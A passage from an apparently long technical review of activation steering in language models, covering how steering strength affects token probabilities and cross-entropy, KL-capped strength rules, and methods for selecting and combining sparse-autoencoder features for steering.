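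They prove that, in a given context, a token's probability rises to one peak and then falls as α increases. The exceptions are target tokens with the highest log-odds of all, which rise throughout, and off-target tokens with the lowest, which fall throughout. Off-target tokens always peak at a lower strength than target tokens. If a token's peak is at a negative strength, its probability is already falling at α = 0. Steering therefore has a useful range, in which off-target tokens are falling while many target tokens are still rising. Above that range, the probability concentrates on a few tokens.

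The target concept's total probability always increases with steering strength, following an S-shaped curve, as in the last column of the three-token table. Target tokens that are past their peak lose probability only to other target tokens. If a concept contains neither the token with the highest log-odds nor the one with the lowest, its probability approaches zero as steering gets stronger in either direction.

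The last theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ for the token that actually comes next, which is the loss that training minimises. For small α, steering raises it by

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and the variance is over its possible next tokens. There is no term proportional to α, so a small step in either direction makes predictions worse, and doubling the step quadruples the damage. This depends on the assumption of perfect training, since a model that already has the lowest possible loss can only get worse. Real models are imperfect, so a small step could in principle improve their predictions on some text.

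### Real transformers

In the simplified model, a very large α puts all the probability on the tokens with the highest log-odds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a different limit for real transformers. Each layer normalises its input, so what later layers add to the residual stream stays bounded as α grows. Eventually $\alpha v$ outweighs the rest of the stream, and the final normalisation cancels the factor α. The logits approach $W\,\mathrm{LN}(v)$, where LN is the normalisation and $W$ is now the transformer's final map to logits. This limit does not depend on the prompt, so the model predicts the same next-token distribution after any text. Cross-entropy levels off instead of growing as $\alpha^2$.

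The tests of the theory covered 11 models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and 12 concepts such as joy, evil, lying and coding. Each steering vector was built from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that did not, then added at every prompt position, usually in a middle layer.

The probabilities of most of the plotted tokens rose, peaked and fell as α increased, while a few rose throughout. The plot covers only the eight most likely tokens at α = 200, so it is evidence about tokens that strong steering favours, not about the whole vocabulary. With steering at intermediate layers, the tokens that came to dominate generally did not have the most extreme log-odds, contrary to the simplified model. With steering at the final layer they did, probably because little nonlinear processing remains after it.

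To estimate how often the steered model expressed a concept, the study sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether each completion expressed it. Most curves of this probability against strength were S-shaped, but those for early layers and for harder concepts, such as lying, were less regular. In some cases punctuation became the most likely token. For "evil" in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the early rise, so at least some of the irregularities came from the measurement.

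The predictions about cross-entropy were the most accurate. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 in all the models and levelled off at large strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest strength at which the probabilities still depend on the prompt and haven't collapsed onto a few tokens. They suggest then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the increase in cross-entropy within a set limit.

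### Does this apply to SAE directions?

The theory concerns difference-of-means vectors. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test SAE features and leave them to future work.

Several of the results should also hold for other steering vectors, because they don't depend on where the vector came from. The rise and fall of single tokens requires only that the logits change roughly linearly with α and at different rates. The cross-entropy formula holds for any direction in a perfectly trained model, with $g$ in place of $M$. The large-α limit holds for any nonzero vector, and could explain why Claude 3 Sonnet repeated a single token indefinitely when Templeton and colleagues clamped features to around 100 times their maximum.

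The guarantee that the target concept becomes more likely holds for a difference of means but not for an SAE's decoder directions. A difference of means comes from contexts in which the target tokens are more likely. An SAE learns its decoder directions by reconstructing activations, so the tokens with the largest $g$ need not match the feature's label. If they are unrelated to the label, a higher strength will promote the wrong tokens. Computing $g$ in a few contexts before generating any text would check for this with little compute.

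### Why equal steps have unequal effects

Two decoder directions of length 1 can have very different effects at the same strength. To second order in α, the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token distributions is half the variance of the logit shifts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\sim p}(g_i)$$

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for vectors added just before the map to logits. Shifting every logit by the same amount produces zero variance, and a large shift to the logit of a very unlikely token adds little variance.

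In the three-token example, the variance at α = 0 is 0.36, so the formula gives 0.18 nats at α = 1 and 0.72 at α = 2. The true values of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\alpha)$, where $p_\alpha$ is the steered distribution, are 0.26 and 1.18. The formula is too low here, but Entesari and colleagues point out that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound in general.

For steering at an intermediate layer, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use the same approximation in matrix form. With $\delta h$ for the added vector and $J$ as above, it is

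$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h,\qquad G=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J$$

The matrix in brackets is the Fisher information of the softmax, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in the logits. $G$ expresses that sensitivity in terms of the activation at the steered layer. If $d$ is an eigenvector of $G$, a strength of 5 changes the distribution by 0.125 nats when the eigenvalue is 0.01, but by only 0.0000125 nats when it is 0.000001.

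Differences of this size exist in real models. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred of 768 dimensions, and the effective number of dimensions was 2% to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2%, or about eight dimensions out of 4,096, although this estimate uses an approximation that keeps only 50 dimensions. Most directions therefore barely affect the next token, but they could still affect later tokens, which $G$ does not measure.

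Wang and colleagues use $G$ to find the edit that changes a concept by a given amount with the smallest total KL divergence. They tested this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and compared methods at the same change in the concept's probability. They measured side effects by the KL divergence over all tokens outside the concept.

On GPT-2 Small, contrastive activation addition had a median of 1.42 times the side effects of FishBack, and FishBack did better in 69% of cases. For activation addition, the median ratio was 6.52. The most direct evidence that the geometry matters comes from a version of FishBack that penalizes movement equally in all directions. Its side effects were 1.3 times as large as those of standard FishBack on GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 and 2.5 times as large in the early and middle layers of the two 8B models. In the deepest layers tested in those models,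 there was no significant difference. These results cover only single-token grammatical changes, so the gain for broader concepts is unknown.

The same direction can also have different effects in different contexts, because the variance depends on $p$. With the shifts from the three-token example, the variance is 0.72 if the three tokens are equally likely, but 0.006 if "city" has a probability of 99.8% and the other two have 0.1% each. A small step therefore changes the distribution more than 100 times as much when the tokens are equally likely.

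### Rules that cap the KL divergence

Despite this, nearly all steering methods use one fixed strength for every input, according to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which instead learns to compute the strength from the context. Another approach is to fix the allowed KL divergence and let α vary. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, choose the largest strength from a list $A$ of candidates that stays within a limit ε:

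$$\alpha^*=\max\{\alpha\in A:\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\alpha)\le\varepsilon\}$$

Suppose the candidate values of α are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and the limit is 0.5 nats. In the three-token example, the KL divergences are 0.05, 0.26, 1.18 and 4.13, so the rule gives α = 1. In the context where "city" has a probability of 99.8%, the divergence is only 0.06 nats at α = 2 and 1.46 at α = 4, so the rule gives α = 2. A KL cap allows stronger steering where the model is more confident. That may be necessary to displace the most likely word, but the model can also be confident because of grammar or a half-finished word, and stronger steering isn't useful there.

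Applying the rule at every token requires an extra run of the later layers for each candidate. Zhao and colleagues' program apparently sets the strength only once, before it starts generating text, since they list the search as a separate 130-millisecond step and report no measurable delay during generation. However, their formula depends on the text so far, which suggests a new choice at each token.

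They describe their rule as a simplification of one by Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, but the older rule works differently. At each token, it compares the unsteered distribution with the one produced by steering at α = 2, counting only the most likely tokens of each. It then uses the KL divergence itself as the strength:

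$$\alpha_i=\min\big(\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde p_{\alpha=2}),\,2\big)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution over those tokens. The limit of 2 applies to the strength, so nothing caps the KL divergence of the actual edit. The two rules can also respond in opposite ways. If we ignore the restriction to likely tokens, the older rule gives α = 1.18 in the three-token example and only 0.06 when the model is nearly certain of "city", whereas the KL cap raised the strength from 1 to 2. Scalena and colleagues wanted steering to switch off once the text already had the intended property. In their tests on Mistral 7B, the strength generally dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

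Azizi and colleagues avoid trying out candidates altogether. From their bound on the error in the logits, they derive

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\alpha)\le\tfrac14a^2\alpha^2+\tfrac14La\,\alpha^3+\tfrac1{16}L^2\alpha^4$$

and calculate a strength that keeps the right-hand side within a budget of 0.001 nats. If the logits are exactly linear ($L=0$), this strength is $2\sqrt\varepsilon/a$. They estimate $a$ and $L$ from 50 activations and then use the same α everywhere.

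The guarantee does not cover every token, because the calculation uses the median of $a$ over 50 activations, and half of them respond at least that strongly. But the bound can also be very cautious. In the three-token example, $a$ is 2.5, so a budget of 0.5 nats gives α = 0.57, where the true KL divergence is only 0.07. When Azizi and colleagues used a dense vector to shorten a 7B model's reasoning on mathematics problems, the calculated strength was close to the point where accuracy began to fall.

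All KL caps limit intended changes and side effects alike. A cap at each token also does not determine how far the text drifts over many tokens.

### Why the usable range differs between prompts

The best strength depends partly on the property. Scalena and colleagues found that α = 1 was enough to make Mistral 7B answer in Italian, French or Spanish, while Chinese needed more. The best strength also depends on the prompt, because steering must be stronger when the model gives a higher probability to its unsteered continuation. In the three-token example, raising the base logit of "city" from 3 to 5 moves the peak in the probability of "bridge" from α = 2.05 to α = 3.05.

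Gao, Zhang and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in their paper on the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis. For a given prompt, let $v_d$ be the vector from the current activation to one that would produce fluent text about the concept. The ideal edit would move exactly along $v_d$. A steering vector averaged over many examples has one part along $v_d$ and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can favour the target concept or competing ones, depending on its angle around $v_d$. The paper models $v_d$ as the axis of a cylinder, with some sectors around the axis more sensitive to steering than others.

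Researchers tested the effect of shrinking the perpendicular part of the steering vectors for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. When they left that part intact, both the concept and corrupted output appeared at lower steering strengths. Removing it entirely gave the most stable text. When they mapped individual prompts in more detail, the favourable angles stayed much the same as the strength increased.

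They also argue that $v_d$ does not determine the favourable angles, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. With the earlier three directions 120° apart, for instance, adding the first concept gives the same vector as subtracting the other two. If this is right, two prompts with similar $v_d$ may still need very different strengths. Across pairs of prompts, the similarity of $v_d$ indeed had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the difference in the strengths at which the concept first appeared.

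This is good evidence that the similarity of $v_d$ is a poor guide to the right strength, but weaker evidence for the cylinder. A language model judged when the concept had appeared, so the measured strengths may be noisy, and noise would also push the correlation towards zero. Other information, such as the unsteered token probabilities, might predict the range better. The experiments used dense vectors, but an SAE direction can deviate from $v_d$ in the same way. Until someone finds a reliable predictor, a strength tuned on one prompt needs testing on many others.

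## Why a feature that detects a concept may fail to produce it

Steering with a feature may not make the model write about the concept in the feature's label, even at a well-tuned strength. The label describes the texts on which the feature is active, which depend on the SAE's encoder. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction, and the effect depends on how later layers process it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is active on the word "primary". When they steered with it after "She saw a", a low strength changed nothing, and a high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 worked much better. At the right strength, it made the model continue with a girl whose hair was a mess, even though "hair" was not among the tokens on which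 the feature was most active.

A likely reason is that the model predicts the next token at every position. After "primary", the later layers use the current word to predict "school". For the model to write "hair", the signal has to be present one position earlier, where the current word might be "her". A feature that makes the model write a word can therefore be active on quite different words.

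### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues define two scores to separate these roles. Both start from the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and its map to logits directly to the decoder direction, skipping the layers in between:

$$\ell(d)=W\,\mathrm{LN}(d)$$

The 20 tokens with the highest values form the feature's token list. The logits approach the same expression under extremely strong steering. At useful strengths, the skipped layers can still change the outcome, as they did for "primary".

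For the input score, the researchers collected 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and took the token with the highest activation from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens and $L$ is the token list, then

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|T\cap L|}{|T|}$$

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82, and the "hair" feature has 0.

The output score requires an intervention. They ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by 10 times the highest activation of any feature at that point. Then they found the listed token with the best rank $r$ in the model's predictions, and its probability $p$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

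$$P=\Big(1-\frac rV\Big)\,p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and steering moves "hair" from rank 5,000 with a probability of 0.00001 to rank 1 with a probability of 0.8. $P$ rises by about 0.8, so the output score is about 0.8. The rank hardly matters here because a token with a probability of at least 1% must be among the top 100, which makes the factor in brackets at least 0.999. Since $P_{\text{unsteered}}$ is close to zero on a neutral prompt, the score is in effect the probability of the best listed token after steering, and one forward pass per feature is enough to compute it.

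The "hair" feature scored 0.81, and the "primary" feature scored 0.000005. Among 6,800 random features from all layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and those in between usually scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and these often promoted words that accompany the concept. One feature for "contact", for example, made the model repeat "lenses".

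A feature with a low output score may still have an effect, because it may promote tokens missing from its list. This is more likely in early layers, where the logit lens skips most of the network.

### What filtering by output score gains

To test the score, Arad and colleagues steered the model with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how often the listed tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Even a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Excluding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Layer depth explains only part of the gain, because features from later layers averaged about 0.8 before filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 after it.

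This test uses the same token list as the output score, so some improvement was almost inevitable. AXBENCH provides a more independent test. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The following scores are for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

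| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AXBENCH result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

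Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over the original AXBENCH result. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the gain was 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The rest of the gain came from the rerun, which used a different sample of instructions.

The comparison with other methods also favours the SAE, because its filtered averages cover only concepts whose features passed the threshold, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. The output score seems to find better features, but these results don't show that SAE steering has caught up with supervised methods. The filter may also remove the feature for the particular concept someone needs.

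### Do clearer features steer better?

If labels were a good guide to steering, SAEs with more interpretable features should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs, 30 on each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Each set of 30 covered five architectures at six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. They scored interpretability by testing automated labels, much as Cunningham and colleagues did, and scored steering success with AXBENCH. They averaged both scores over 100 features per SAE.

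The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.298. Without ties, τ is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. Among SAEs grouped by sparsity, the correlation was statistically significant only in the sparsest group.

Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer well. Their criterion, Δ Token Confidence, measures how much amplifying a feature changes the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens:

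$$C_k(p)=-\frac1k\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\ln p_j,\qquad \Delta C_k=C_k(p_{\text{steered}})-C_k(p)$$

A negative $\Delta C_k$ means that the top of the distribution has become more concentrated, and a positive one that it has become flatter. They ranked features by the size of the change in either direction, tested several groups from the extremes, and kept the group that steered best for each SAE. The best setting was $k=1$, where the formula reduces to

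$$\Delta C_1=\ln\frac{\max_i p_i}{\max_i p_{i,\text{steered}}}$$

This criterion does not depend on which token is most likely. In the earlier example with "viaduct", "bridge" and "city", $\Delta C_1$ falls from 0.69 at α = 2 to 0.15 at α = 4, although the KL divergence rises from 1.18 to 4.13 nats. At α = 4, "viaduct" has replaced "city" as the most likely token, with a similar probability, so $\Delta C_1$ is small. The criterion can therefore miss features that replace one confident prediction with another.

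Even so, it did better than the output score on all three models.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Compared with using unselected features, selecting features by Δ Token Confidence raised the score by 146%, 133% and 104% on the three models, while selecting them by output score raised it by 75%, 70% and 80%. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this is the average difference between those gains in percentage points. The scores in the table are 41%, 37% and 13% higher with Δ Token Confidence than with the output score. The output score was better in three of the 15 combinations of model and architecture.

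Some of the advantage may be luck, because each SAE's result comes from the best of several groups of features. In the preprint *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), these included groups of only one to five features from either end of the ranking.

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell almost to zero (Kendall's τ = 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability can't predict which SAEs have the best steering features. However, the interpretability scores came from a random sample of each SAE's features, not from the selected ones. The small groups also make the steering scores noisier, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The result is a good reason not to choose an SAE by its average interpretability, but it doesn't show that a clear label is useless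 for choosing between features in the same SAE.

### The best detector is not the best steering vector

Linear probes show mathematically why detecting and producing a concept can require different directions. A probe is a vector $w$ whose inner product with the activation, $w\cdot h$, predicts whether a concept is present. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the activations within each group. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best probe is

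$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The usual dense steering vector is $\Delta\mu$ itself. The two directions are the same if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, but generally differ if the variance is larger in some directions than in others.

Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The concept raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so $\Delta\mu=(1,0)$. The best probe is proportional to (1, −0.9). It subtracts most of the second coordinate because this cancels noise that the two share. A random example with the concept then scores higher than a random one without it 95% of the time, compared with 76% when the probe reads only the first coordinate. But a steering step of length 1 along the probe would raise the first coordinate by only 0.74 and lower the second, which the concept does not affect, by 0.67.

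Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large λ gives $\Delta\mu$. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For a fair comparison, they used steering strengths that produced the same average KL divergence on neutral sentences.

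Probing worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per dimension, or slightly above it. At those values, the probes ranked a random pair of examples correctly 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for $\Delta\mu$. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives directions much closer to $\Delta\mu$. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$. In a test of ten layers in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to $\Delta\mu$ as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

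The gap varies by concept. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$, and an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

They did not test SAEs, but SAEs have a close mathematical parallel. The encoder's vector acts as a probe, while the decoder direction is trained to reconstruct the model's activation. For a single feature whose value is always 0 or 1, the decoder direction with the smallest squared error is exactly the mean difference, $\Delta\mu$. This supports steering with the decoder direction instead of the encoder's vector. In a real SAE, thousands of features jointly reconstruct the activation, so a feature's decoder direction may not match the mean difference for the concept in its label.

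### Different effects in different contexts

Even with the decoder direction fixed, the later layers can turn the same edit into different changes in the logits. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measure this with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). They remove a feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record the change in the logits for each context $c$:

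$$\Delta^{(c)}=\ell^{(c)}(\hat h-z\,d)-\ell^{(c)}(\hat h)$$

Both terms use the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$, so the reconstruction error cannot cause the difference. FEGA then scales every change to length 1, giving vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and computes their average cosine similarity:

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}v_i\cdot v_k$$

If removing the feature always changes the logits in the same direction, $C$ is 1. But $C$ can be low even when the changes follow a simple pattern. Suppose the change is $v$ in two contexts and $-v$ in two others. Two of the six pairs then have a similarity of 1 and four have −1, so $C$ is −⅓, although all four changes lie on one line. FEGA therefore also checks whether the changes lie on a single line, form several clusters, or lie in a space of a few dimensions, and assigns each feature the most specific pattern that fits.

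Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to three SAEs, each with 65,536 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared value-like features, which hold facts, with pointer-like features, which support operations on the prompt, such as finding an earlier pattern and copying the word that followed it. They chose the value-like features for their role in changing the country that the model associates with a city. The pointer-like features were active on at least 90% of the correctly answered examples of a task.

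| Pattern of logit changes | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 | 3 |
| One line, in both directions | 14 | 0 |
| Several clusters | 12 | 0 |
| A few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| No simple pattern | 8,549 | 233 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

The pointer-like column counts a feature once for each task in which it qualified. Only 0.2% of the value-like features had one consistent direction, while 19% fitted a space of a few dimensions.

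The model relies on the pointer-like features. Removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. Their varied effects make sense, since a copying feature has to help produce "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. No fixed list of promoted words can describe such a feature, so we should not expect adding its direction to produce any particular word.

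The results for value-like features are less discouraging than they look, because FEGA compares changes over the whole vocabulary, and side effects can hide a consistent effect on the intended word. Suppose a feature always shifts the logit of "France" by 3, and also shifts 10,000 other logits by 0.05 each, up or down at random in each context. The average similarity would be only 0.26. FEGA also scales every change to length 1, which gives weak effects as much weight as strong ones.

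Removal also differs from most steering, which adds feature directions. A large addition could have more uniform effects, because very strong steering overwhelms the context, but Hoang and colleagues did not test this.

### Predicting side effects before steering

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) studied addition directly and asked whether measurements that need little compute can identify well-behaved features in advance. Duan tested 300 features in each of four settings: GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M with ReLU SAEs, Gemma-2-2B with JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs. Duan added one decoder direction with α = 1 at the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia. The feature was strongly active in some passages and weakly active or inactive in others, and some passages were chosen at random.

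The first outcome is stability, which measures how closely the logit changes $\Delta\ell_i$ in $n$ contexts align with their average $\overline{\Delta\ell}$:

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\overline{\Delta\ell})\big|$$

A signed version omits the absolute value, so opposite effects lower the score. The other outcome is the spread to other features. At a later layer, Duan used a second SAE to count how many of a fixed set of features changed by more than 0.05, and divided the average count by the average size of the logit change:

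$$\tilde C=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i\#\{j:|\Delta u_{ij}|>0.05\}}{\frac1n\sum_i\|\Delta\ell_i\|+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta u_{ij}$ is the change in later feature $j$ in context $i$, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without the division, features with almost no effect would look the cleanest.

The predictors can be computed without steering the model. They include how often a feature is active, which features are active with it, the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors, and how strongly its decoder direction $d$ directly affects the logits. Another is crowding, the average absolute cosine similarity between $d$ and its nearest neighbours. Crowding should matter because a small step $\alpha d$ changes later feature $j$ by about $\alpha\,\nabla u_j\cdot d$, so a direction that overlaps with many others is likely to change many later features.

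A regression on these predictors, excluding activation size, ranked unseen features moderately well. Its rank correlation with signed stability was 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. Its rank correlation with the number of later features that changed was 0.56, 0.61, 0.38 and 0.63, in the same order. How often a feature was active was a much weaker predictor.

For each setting, Duan then used the regression to pick the 25 to 32 features with the best predicted behaviour and the same number with the worst, and steered with both groups in new contexts. The table shows the correlation for the strongest single predictor, and its other columns compare the best group with the worst.

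| Model | Strongest single predictor | Stability (best / worst) | Spread per unit of effect (best / worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Crowding, for spread (0.47) | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct logit effect, for spread (0.39) | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Encoder vector length, for stability (0.35) | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
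| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct logit effect, for spread (0.46) | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

So the method transfers between models better than any single rule does. Selection improved both outcomes only in GPT-2, where the advantage in spread weakened when Duan doubled the strength. In Llama, replacing the SAE with one four times as large preserved the predictive signal but changed which outcome improved with selection.

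The differences between models are much larger than those between the groups. They may reflect the number of layers after the edit: one in Pythia, four in GPT-2, 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama, where stability was lowest. With more layers, the context can alter the effect at more points. Duan did not test this explanation, and the larger models also have different types of SAE from the two small ones. The low stability in Gemma does agree with Hoang and colleagues' results at the same layer with different SAEs.

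Neither outcome measures whether the model writes about the intended concept. A feature could be stable and affect few others while consistently promoting the wrong words. Duan's predictors are therefore useful for choosing between features that already pass a test such as the output score.

### What it costs to measure effects

Reading labels takes almost no effort for published SAEs, because sites such as Neuronpedia provide feature activations and descriptions. For a new SAE, scoring the interpretability of 1,000 features took Wang and colleagues about 8 to 12 minutes on two data-centre GPUs.

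Measuring an effect on the next token also takes little compute. The output score needs one forward pass per feature. Δ Token Confidence needs two, but the unsteered pass is the same for every feature. Scoring a dictionary of 16,384 features therefore takes about 16,384 passes over a prompt of a few words. However, each score comes from only one context. Duan's measurements used 16 contexts of each type, or about 14,000 steered passes for 300 features.

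Generating and judging whole answers takes far more time and money. In the preprint, the AXBENCH test of 100 features took 15 to 23 hours on the same two GPUs and cost about $5 in fees for the judging model, or 9 to 14 minutes and 5 cents per feature. At that rate, testing all 16,384 features would take about three and a half to just over five months. It takes much less time and money to shortlist features by label, measure their effects on the next token in several contexts, and generate full answers only with those that pass.

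## How several features are combined into one intervention

Even a feature that steers well may cover only part of a concept, like each of the eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE. The obvious remedy is to add several decoder directions at once:

$$h'=h+\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i d_i$$

The methods below differ in how they choose the set $S$ and the weights $\alpha_i$.

### How the total push grows

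If $k$ directions of length 1 have an average cosine similarity of $c$, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{k+k(k-1)c}$$

Sixteen features, each added at a strength of 4, sum to a vector of length 16 if $c=0$ and about 25 if $c=0.1$. The projection on each feature's own direction grows by a larger factor, from 4 to an average of 10, because each of the other 15 features contributes 0.4 on average. Features with negative similarities partly cancel, and the three directions 120° apart in the earlier example ($c=-\tfrac12$) cancel completely.

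Adding features also increases the total strength of the intervention. An experiment that compares one feature at a strength of 4 with 16 features at the same strength is also comparing a vector of length 4 with one at least four times as long, unless the features partly cancel. Rescaling every combined vector to the same length removes this problem but reduces the strength of each feature. At a total length of 16, a single feature gets a strength of 16, while each of 16 perpendicular features gets 4.

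### Choosing features from two sets of texts

A common approach is to collect texts with and without the intended property and compute the difference in each feature's average activation, $\Delta_i=\bar z_i^+-\bar z_i^-$. The features with the largest differences form the set $S$, and their differences can also serve as weights.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use this selection to clean up dense vectors. Their method, SDCV, keeps the $k$ features with the largest $|\Delta_i|$, rebuilds every activation from those features plus the original reconstruction error, and then takes the difference of means. The decoder's bias cancels, which leaves

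$$v=\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i d_i+\Delta e$$

where $\Delta e$ is the difference between the average reconstruction errors. This is the ordinary dense vector minus the contributions of the features left out.

Zhao and colleagues tested SDCV on six concepts, such as refusal and sycophancy, in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured success as the increase in the percentage of answers to 50 prompts that showed the concept. Averaged over the six concepts, the increase was 19.7 percentage points for the dense vector. For SDCV, it was 23.3 points when 1,000 of the SAE's 131,072 features were kept, 21.7 with 2,000, 19.0 with 5,000 and 23.0 with 10,000. A single prompt changes a concept's result by two points, so filtering may help a little, but these results don't identify a best number of features. Success generally fell as the omitted features were mixed back in with increasing weight, so some of those features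 probably make steering less effective.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, observes that many of the most active features encode punctuation and other non-semantic content rather than the concept, and argues for steering with only the most relevant feature. To find it, Xie runs the model on prompts with and without an instruction, counts how often each feature is among the most active at the last prompt token, and discards those that rank highly in both conditions. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, this removed two general programming features from the candidates for writing JSON, neither of which had helped when used for steering.

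The surviving features varied widely in how well they steered the model. Three had labels related to JSON, and steering with each alone produced correct output in 44%, 26% and 0% of cases, compared with 98% for a dense vector. For lower-case text, two features with labels about subjects such as audio and punctuation succeeded in 91% and 92% of cases. Discarding features with punctuation labels would therefore have removed a useful one.

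On the GSM8K mathematics problems, steering with one feature raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 5.8% to 18.9%. A dense vector raised it to 13.0%, and just starting the answer with "Since" raised it to 18.4%. On Gemma-2-9B, the dense vector scored higher than the single feature, 58.7% to 52.2%. Xie did not test several features together, so the results show that one well-chosen feature can be enough for some tasks, but they don't show that one is better than many.

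### Targeting the effect instead of the activation

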